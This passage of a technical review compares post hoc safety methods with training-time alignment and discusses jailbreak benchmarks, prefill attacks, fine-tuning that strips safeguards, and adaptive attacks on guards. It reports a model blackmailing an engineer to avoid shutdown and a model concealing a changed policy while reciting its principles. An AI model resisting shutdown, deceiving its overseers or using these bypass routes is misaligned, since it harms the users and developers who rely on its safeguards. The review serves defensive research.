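Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist but not how common they are. Hewitt grants that some directions may behave linearly. Vectors from averaged activations might be better behaved than ones found by gradient descent, though Hewitt sees no reason to think them more natural. By contrast, Lambert cites work in which persona vectors could be combined algebraically, and AlignEZ raised scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together.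 Combining vectors will probably work much of the time, but an operator still has to test the exact combination and strengths that users will get.

A weighted sum of two rewards defines a ranking of answers regardless of what happens inside the network, and the formula for the best distribution gives guidance a target. Guidance may miss that target, as PARM sometimes did, but one can measure the error. A sum of two steering vectors has no such target, and its effect depends entirely on how the later layers process it.

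### An edit to the weights that amounts to steering

A widely read experiment from November 2026 makes it harder to distinguish steering a model from changing its weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. The smaller model often gets stuck repeating itself during long reasoning. Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

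Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. The difference between the average activations gave a direction u for looping. Astra then looked for columns of weights that write along u into the residual stream, and changed each such column w by

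$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(u \cdot w)\,u$$

At α = 1, the column no longer pushes towards looping. Astra used α = 6 on 64 columns in each of two layers, which reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. This raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 55%. Editing every column along a random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on finding the right direction.

Up to the last step, this is the standard recipe for a steering vector. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that the last step is steering too, because the edited weights push the activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets this strength. Their argument seems right, and it applies beyond this case. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026),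 in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which steering can approximately reproduce the effect of fine-tuning when the changes are small.

The experiment concerned mathematics, not values, and the fault, looping, was unusually easy to identify. Astra's instructions had even mentioned it as a possible problem. The model also already had the mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. It would be much harder to choose eight short texts that show what fairness is than eight that show what looping is.

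Ordinary training could fix much of the same problem quickly. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on its own correct answers. This took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about ten hours for Astra, and 50 training examples were enough. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit reached 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%, while combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62.2%. Syed also found that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as one of the trained edits.

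Changes this small have nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour whether they are made in the weights or outside them. The choice matters more to the operator, who can turn a steering vector on for one user and off for the next, whereas an edit to the weights stays in every copy of the model, including copies that other people download. If training takes nine minutes, avoiding it saves very little time.

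### Choosing between prompts, vectors and rewards

The three approaches differ most in what an operator needs and what can go wrong.

| | Prompt | Activation steering | Reward guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary use of the model | The model's internals | Several finished answers, or next-token scores |
| Preparation | Writing the text | Contrasting examples, then a search for the layer and strength | A trained reward model |
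| Precision | Can state detailed conditions, but compliance varies | Adjustable strength, but a loosely defined effect | Can rank answers that are hard to describe |
| Typical side effects | Copied style, fading over long conversations | Loss of general ability, unexpected combinations | Reward hacking, slower answers |
| Checking | Anyone can read it | Only by testing the steered model | Test the scorer on known preferences, then the output |

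A prompt is the obvious thing to try first because it takes minutes to write and needs no special access. It can replace a reward model when the operator can describe what they want and the language model can already interpret the description. Steering may suit a broad trait that a prompt fails to shift, or a service that can't run extra computation for each answer. A reward model is worth the extra work when people can recognise a better answer but can't explain what makes it better.

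Being able to read a prompt is a limited safeguard, because readers can't reliably tell which instructions affect the model's answers. Anyone who read URIAL's rules on honesty and harmlessness would have assumed that they mattered, but Zhao and colleagues could remove them with almost no effect on the scores. A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers is also an incomplete check. Whichever method operators choose, they have to test the model's answers, and repeat the tests whenever they change the prompt's wording, the steering strength or the base model.

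## Safety tests of methods that leave the weights unchanged

A system can look safe by one measure and fail another. One that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. The claim that a post hoc method is as safe as training could mean any of the following:

- It gives as few harmful answers to ordinary requests, including plainly worded harmful ones.
- It resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
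- It rarely refuses harmless requests.
- It leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- It comes with a guarantee that one can state precisely.

Researchers have tested post hoc methods on each of these, but none of the studies below covers all five.

### A limit on average harm

Reward guidance follows a single score, so somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive that exchange rate from a stated limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses two scoring models trained on pairs of answers. The reward model r scores helpfulness, and the cost model c scores harmfulness. The goal is the RLHF objective with a constraint:

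$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where τ is the harm budget. Safe RLHF, an existing fine-tuning method, pursues the same goal by changing the weights. LARA replaces the constraint with a price λ on each unit of cost, which is legitimate as long as some policy has an average cost below τ. The score becomes r − λc, and for any fixed λ the best distribution is the familiar reweighting formula with this score in place of the reward. Only one number remains to be found, the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

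$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of the reweighted answers, and that average never rises as λ rises. A simple search therefore works, raising λ when the average cost is above τ and lowering it when the average is below τ.

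Suppose again that β = 1 and that the curt, plain and detailed answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that the detailed answer reveals something dangerous and has a harm score of 1, the other two score 0, and the harm budget is 0.1.

| λ | Curt | Plain | Detailed (also the average cost) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
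| 1.55 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The search stops at λ = 1.55. The user still gets the dangerous answer one time in ten, because LARA limits only the average cost across answers.

To fit λ, Chittepu and colleagues had the base model write 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. They repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and, as a precaution, chose a value near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. They also prove that the estimate approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the theorem's constants are enormous. Even if rewards and costs only ranged from −1 to 1, with β = 1 and λ at most 1, its guarantee would require more than nine million answers per prompt, although 20 were enough in the experiments.

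The limit on average cost strictly applies to exact reweighting of complete answers. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, and its strength depends on N, not β, so for best-of-N the limit is really something to check by experiment. It held up well with Llama-3.2-3B and N = 20:

| Harm budget τ | Fitted λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
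| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | none | not achievable |

Near the bottom of the table the required penalty rises sharply, and then no penalty is large enough, because the base model doesn't write enough answers that harmless, which is the coverage limit again. Cost scores, like reward scores, have no absolute meaning, so a cost of −4 is not "safe" in itself. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the two started from different average costs.

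The guarantee is even weaker for token-level methods such as ARGS, which only approximate the optimal next-token probabilities. LARA fits λ to a distribution that these methods don't sample from, so their average cost isn't guaranteed to stay within the budget. Chittepu and colleagues call λ a heuristic in this setting and point out, fairly, that the approximation comes from the decoding methods, not from LARA.

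### A guarantee for every answer

In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for a stronger guarantee, that every answer stays within its cost budget with probability one. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a budget, 10 in the experiments, and subtracts the cost of each block of text as it is generated. If three successive blocks have costs of 3, 4 and 5, the budget runs out in the third block, and the search should avoid that continuation.

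In the theory, any answer that exhausts its budget receives an infinite penalty. A policy with a nonzero chance of producing such an answer has an infinite expected penalty, so if the best policy's expected penalty is finite, it stays within budget almost surely.

This is a neat argument, but it assumes quite a lot:

- The cost model can score unfinished text.
- Costs are never negative, so later text can't earn back what earlier text spent.
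- At least one policy can stay within the budget.
- The system finds the best policy exactly.

The theorem also defines harm by the cost model's score, so a dangerous answer with a low score counts as safe.

In practice, InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and a limited search over blocks of text. A small trained network predicts whether an unfinished answer will stay within budget. On test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% did with Beaver-7B, which has had safety training. The other 9% or so of Alpaca-7B's answers exceeded the budget, which in theory an ideal system would never do. The same cost model enforced the budget and measured compliance with it.

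Ji and colleagues also ran ARGS with a safety penalty. It often stayed within the safety limit, but mostly by giving very short answers, which contain less text that could count against the limit. The researchers left jailbreaks to future work.

### Plainly worded harmful requests

The LARA paper has the most direct comparison with safety fine-tuning. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B and answered 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails. A separate pair of published reward and cost models scored the answers. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall, and best-of-20 with the fitted λ had the best balance among the post hoc methods. Best-of-20 was about as harmless as SafeDPO, a variant of DPO designed for safety, and more helpful.

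With λ = 0, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers. With λ well above the fitted value, its answers were less helpful and only slightly safer than at the fitted value. ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding were less harmful than the unguided model but also less helpful.

GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, gave less favorable results. It also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its scores for best-of-20 barely changed whether λ was zero, fitted or too high. Chittepu and colleagues explain that this judge tends to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published scoring models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same judge's harmlessness scores did improve with λ in all three token-level methods. Perhaps the fitted λ changes best-of-20's answers in ways that cost models can detect and other judges mostly can't.

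*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only when a guard model, a classifier for harmful text, flags the answer. The guard checks the answer every 20 tokens, while the system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. After a flag, the system deletes the held-back tokens, and the model writes a short criticism of its own answer before continuing. The system tries this up to five times.

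Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails. A separate classifier measured the share of harmful answers, and GPT-4o judged the quality of each answer by comparing it with one it had written.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28 | not reported for all answers |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55 | 0.01 |
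| ARGS on every token | 11.59 | 53.12 |
| CARE, rewriting with no special instruction | 10.06 | 58.34 |
| CARE with ARGS | 6.59 | 56.20 |
| CARE with self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 |

In these tests, contrastive decoding subtracts the token scores of an uncensored model. Applied to every token at full strength, it roughly halved the number of harmful answers but ruined nearly all the others. Intervening only in flagged passages made the answers from ARGS, a reward-guided decoding method, both safer and better. Rewriting without further guidance had little effect, presumably because the model tends to produce similar text again.

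Users waited for the equivalent of 57 tokens on average. Holding back more text lowered the harmful share to about 1%, but raised the wait to 120 tokens and gradually reduced quality. An operator can therefore make responses to plain requests considerably safer, but the longer wait and lower quality affect every user. The experiments included no jailbreaks aimed at the guard.

### Published jailbreaks

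Two studies from 2026 tested frozen models against prompts written to defeat their safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, change the input in a way that users can't see. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. Their method, TSA, nudges those numbers until the answer becomes less harmful. OpenAI's moderation service, an automatic classifier, scores each answer in 13 categories of harm, and the highest score becomes the quantity Φ to reduce. TSA has no access to the classifier's internals, so it estimates the right direction by trial:

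$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\; U_i$$

Here X holds the prompt's embeddings, each U_i is random noise and μ sets its size. Noise that raises the harm score shifts the step in the opposite direction. TSA takes a small step against g and generates a new answer, repeating up to ten times until the score falls below 0.1. The altered embeddings always stayed closer to the original tokens than to any others.

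The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the moderation service flagged, out of 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
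| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

On Llama, three other defences left between 85 and 199 jailbreaks flagged, and two of them raised the number of flagged answers to plain requests.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because TSA used the service that graded its answers to decide when to stop. A filter that replaced every flagged answer with a fixed refusal would also score zero, with only one call to the service. TSA would be better than that filter if its replacement answers were more useful, but Saglam and Kalogerias didn't measure usefulness. Their check on 210 harmless prompts didn't measure it either. Harm scores did not rise, but a needless refusal would also get a low harm score.

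The TSA paper acknowledges that the method amplifies a model's safety training but can't fully replace it. The results for Gemma fit this, although the paper suggests that Gemma's smaller embeddings may also be to blame. A prompt that needed correction took about 10 to 30 seconds.

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate system to read each request before the model does. This system either blocks the request or adds a risk report to the prompt ahead of the user's words. The method suits operators who only rent access to a model. The static version uses a guard model with 4 billion parameters that reads the request once, while the agentic version uses a larger model that can call several analysis tools before it decides.

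The tests used five published families of jailbreak against four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking. One family's success rate against DeepSeek-R1 fell from 75% to 14% with the static version and to 3% with the agentic version. The table shows the results for all five families against Qwen3-Thinking on requests from the AdvBench dataset.

| Defence | Least successful family (%) | Average (%) | Most successful family (%) |
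|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 89 | 100 |
| Static | 20 | 54 | 70 |
| Agentic, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 25 | 54 |
| Agentic, GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 29 | 50 |

The family of attacks that was hardest to block still succeeded 42% to 69% of the time against this model, depending on the defence and the set of requests. Low success rates can also be misleading if attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

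The success rates overstate the harm, because Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer shows no signs of refusal. One family of attacks counted as successful 82% of the time against the undefended Qwen3-Thinking, yet its answers had an average harm score of 1.00, the lowest possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Under the defences, the average harm score for this model never exceeded 2.33, or 1.39 with the agentic version. Their listed measures include attack success, toxicity and the number of extra tokens, but not needless refusals, which would probably rise when a model reads a warning before every request.

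### Adding a defence to a safety-trained model

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a student project at the National University of Singapore, compared safety from training with safety added afterwards. It applied three defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has safety training, and to Dolphin, a Llama 3 model without it. The defences were a filter that rewrites prompts and adds safety instructions, activation steering, and a pipeline in which one model rewrites the request, another answers it and a third can reject the answer.

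| Defence | Safety-trained: before | Safety-trained: after | Other model: before | Other model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Steering | 0.385 | 0.315 | 0.520 | 0.295 |
| Three-model pipeline | 0.33 | 0 | not stated | 0 |

The figures are the share of unsafe prompts that got past the safeguards. Wong and colleagues conclude that the safety-trained model was safer under every defence, but in their results it was clearly safer only with the prompt filter. With steering, the other model did slightly better, and under the pipeline both models scored zero. The gap under steering is too small to mean much, since the safety-trained model's score without any defence varied from 0.33 to 0.385 between tests.

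Every defence improved the safety-trained model, so the benefits of training and the added defences add up to some extent. Training plus the prompt filter let through 28% of unsafe prompts, compared with 36% for training alone and 55% for the filter alone. Training plus steering was no better than steering alone. The pipeline's score of 0% is hard to interpret without a count of needless refusals, because a judge that rejected everything would get the same score.

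How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a trained model answers 20% of harmful requests and a monitor catches half of all harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 10% get through. If the monitor catches only requests that the model would have refused anyway, 20% still get through. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes this problem.

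### A trained adapter behind a gate

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a hybrid that leaves the original weights alone but trains a safety adapter. A small separate network, the gate, reads the model's internal state after the prompt and gives a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

where W is the original weight matrix, ΔW is the adapter's change to it, and h and h′ are the layer's input and output. At g = 0 the model is exactly the original, and at g = 1 the adapter is fully on. The gate learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, while the adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The system computes g once, before the answer begins.

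The gate's value is evident from a comparison of CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an always-on adapter, all trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Measure (%) | Original | Fine-tuned | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions on HarmBench | 32.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Needless refusals | 2.8 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
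| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

The fall in harmful completions from 32.3% to 0.5% comes from training, since the ungated adapter reached zero. The gate preserved most of the mathematical ability that the other two methods lost, and caused fewer needless refusals. It didn't protect general knowledge, where CLEAR had the lowest score of the four. CLEAR should leave harmless questions alone, so this result suggests that the gate was at least partly open for some exam questions. With a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, harmful completions fell from 9.5% to zero, but needless refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%.

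CLEAR therefore supports applying trained safety selectively more than it supports doing without training. Its adapter stays fixed once training ends, which avoids a known risk of updating weights during use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that such updates can weaken a model's existing safeguards.

### Attackers who know about the defence

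Published jailbreaks are an easy test for a new defence because they were designed to beat other systems. A determined attacker would study the new defence and look for requests that it misses. Several of the defences above rely on scoring models that anyone can use, so an attacker could try out requests on those models in advance.

Only *CLEAR* includes attacks adapted to the system under test, and it calls the experiment exploratory. The attacks disturbed Gemma's internal activations at three depths. They succeeded 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of the time against a defence based on CLEAR, compared with 22% to 47% against the fine-tuned model and 31% to 54% against the always-on adapter. These results are encouraging, but anyone able to alter a model's activations could presumably switch off the adapter instead. A user who can only type, and who searches for harmful requests that the gate classifies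 as harmless, is a more realistic threat. *CLEAR* acknowledges that such requests can bypass the adapter, but the experiments don't measure how hard they are to find.

The tests of LARA, InferenceGuard and CARE used no jailbreaks. Saglam and Kalogerias, Xu and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues used existing jailbreaks without adapting them to the defences. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who can observe the system's answers and write prompts strategically, but they did not adjust their attack prompts in response to anything the defence did.

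These studies also kept each defence fixed during the test. Huang argued for post hoc safety on the grounds that a defence outside the weights could change as soon as the attack does. Testing that claim would require an attacker and a defender who take turns, a record of how long each takes to respond, and a rival team that is allowed to retrain the model.

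## Experiments on alignment built in during training

Prompts, rewards and filters act on a model whose weights are already set. Training can shape how the model tends to behave before any of these are applied, and it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. Experiments from 2026 suggest that both approaches work to some extent, though further training can undo much of the effect.

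### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Pretraining data contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers about models that deceive their testers. A model might learn from this text that AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly itself when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They varied what the models read about AI:

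- The unfiltered model read ordinary text, with its usual share of material about AI.
- The filtered model read the same text without the 8% to 9% that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI or portraying intelligent machines as sinister.
- The misalignment model read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems do the wrong thing when the stakes are high.
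- The alignment model read as many synthetic documents in which AI systems do the right thing.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

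All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. The results shown here for the fine-tuned models come from tests with a prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Misalignment rate (%) | Before fine-tuning, matched questions | Before, unmatched | After fine-tuning, matched | After, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
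| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misalignment documents | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Alignment documents | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The alignment documents made a large difference, which carried over to situations they didn't cover and persisted after identical fine-tuning. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% probably reflects the lack of a clear preference more than a leaning towards bad behaviour.

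In the third row, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI unexpectedly ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the misalignment documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate after fine-tuning was 42% to 43%, so the tone of the text does seem to matter at that stage.

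The experiment also allows a rough comparison with prompting, a post hoc method. When the prompt described the model only as an AI assistant, the fine-tuned unfiltered model chose badly 41% of the time. Describing it as helpful, honest and harmless lowered this to 34%, while training on the alignment documents lowered it to 12% without that description. A one-sentence prompt is weak, however, and the experiment didn't test a longer one or reward guidance.

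A more awkward comparison is with OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model of similar size from another developer, which scored 8% on the matched questions with the same prompt. It was much more capable, so better conventional training may achieve the same result. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the safety examples in their fine-tuning data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their questions concerned deception and power-seeking. A more suitable fine-tuning set may have had the same effect as the alignment documents.

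Adding the documents only during an extra one billion tokens of training at the end, half of them synthetic, also gave a rate of 9% after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating the most compute-intensive part of pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

### How far the effect carries

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents and then trained it to reason. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect.

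On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. In most of the chat tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did no better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests the documents may help by drawing attention to alignment as a topic, whatever behaviour they depict.

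Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had more success in *Teaching Claude Why*, using texts about the constitution that sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, along with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. In one fictional test scenario, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer over an affair. The documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

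They also found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour has surprisingly little effect by itself. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the right choice in situations closely resembling the test scenarios lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Similar examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well and improved behaviour more on other tests.

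The strongest argument for this kind of training is probably that it seems to improve behaviour in situations nobody wrote examples for, whereas a reward model or filter has to detect a problem when it appears. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover, and that the methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

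Baines, Bostock and colleagues (September 2026) report less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest crew later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

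In conversation, the altered model still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit, so an operator who asked about its principles would not have noticed the change. The charter's rules also carried over only partly when the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate them. Compliance with two such rules was 53%, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues note that leading developers may have better methods. But customers often fine-tune models on their own data, and a small amount of that data could evidently override the alignment a developer built in earlier. A separate guard or reward model has the advantage that fine-tuning the base model doesn't change it.

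### Safety reflections in pretraining

Another approach trains the model to check its own text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a small safety classifier inserts a verdict of safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict also names the kind of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text. The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is unsafe. Fine-tuning uses examples in the same format.

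The result resembles CARE, the post hoc method in which a separate guard checks an answer every 20 tokens, except that the model checks its own answer. Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The reflecting model resisted jailbreaks better than both a conventionally trained model and SafeLM, whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data.

The model that began learning to reflect in pretraining recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned only in fine-tuning, but it raised slightly more false alarms. It also kept reflecting through more hostile fine-tuning.

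That robustness depends on who runs the model. When attackers fine-tuned it on harmful answers, 7% of their later harmful requests succeeded, compared with more than 75% for the other two models. In this test, the developer mixed 30 of its own examples into the attackers' data and made every reply begin with a reflection. Without these two precautions, the success rate rose to 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate from zero to about 21%. So a safeguard trained into the weights can still rely on the developer's control over how people use the model, as a post hoc filter does.

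### Removing knowledge and suppressing its use

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model, so it may be safer to leave dangerous material out of training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

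Post hoc methods can only suppress knowledge, which leaves it in the model but makes it less likely to come out. Safety fine-tuning, filters, steering vectors and reward guidance all do this, so anyone who can run the model without the safeguard, or fine-tune it, can recover the knowledge. If the model never learned it, an attacker has to supply it through further training or in the prompt. Limited coverage, which is a handicap for post hoc alignment, then works against the attacker.

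However, Kimi is a weak example of removal. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33% on the hacking test, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement despite the cut. If each attempt succeeded independently 81% of the time, two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, so the cut would barely hinder an attacker who tried again. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, Moonshot held back material from the later stages, and K3.1 Pro presumably retains whatever Kimi K3 learned about attacks in pretraining.

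Even thorough removal of harmful training data can fail, because models can infer harmful answers from what remains. Li and colleagues showed this with small models in an invented medical world. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless because patients need to know about side effects, but naming drug B to someone who asked how to cause heart failure counted as harmful. A model trained only on harmless statements could still reverse them to produce dangerous answers. It did so 31% of the time when attackers wrote the opening of its reply, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

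Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates of dangerous answers close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Safety reflections kept accuracy at 75%, with dangerous answers at 8% and 2%. Because removal lowers accuracy on safe questions, it probably works best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to deduce. It is less suitable for hacking, since finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as writing secure software.

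Removal also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including the people who defend computer systems. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, describes a possible compromise that confines sensitive knowledge to separate modules that can be switched on or off. A company could then decide who gets access when the model is used, but only if it had planned for this in pretraining.

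### Safety that acts on the first few tokens

When the knowledge stays in the model, safety fine-tuning has to stop people from getting at it. Li and colleagues cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which showed that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is a weakness. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers a harmful request with an apology and a refusal 99% of the time, and begins with "Sure, here is" the other 1%. After "Sure, here is", it continues much as the pretrained model would and gives the harmful information 90% of the time. An ordinary user then gets that information in fewer than 1% of replies, but someone who can write the opening words of the reply gets it in 90%. In the GGRO experiments, attacks of this kind succeeded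 54% of the time against the unguided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Later work has found other signs of shallowness. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Jiaming Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They also cite work from 2026 which finds that safety training acts like a yes-or-no classifier relying on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and that later post-training can weaken it. Earlier studies had shown that ten harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training.

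Alignment built in during training may not have to be shallow. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. How a model learns safe behaviour may therefore matter as much as whether the behaviour is learned in its weights.

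An added layer can act on the part of a reply that fine-tuning barely changes. Reward guidance applies to every token, and a guard can stop an answer halfway through. However, anyone who copies the model's weights gets its safety training but not the added layer, and further fine-tuning can remove that training. Both layers are therefore imperfect, but their benefits partly added up when students in Singapore tested them together.

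### A cost of changing the weights

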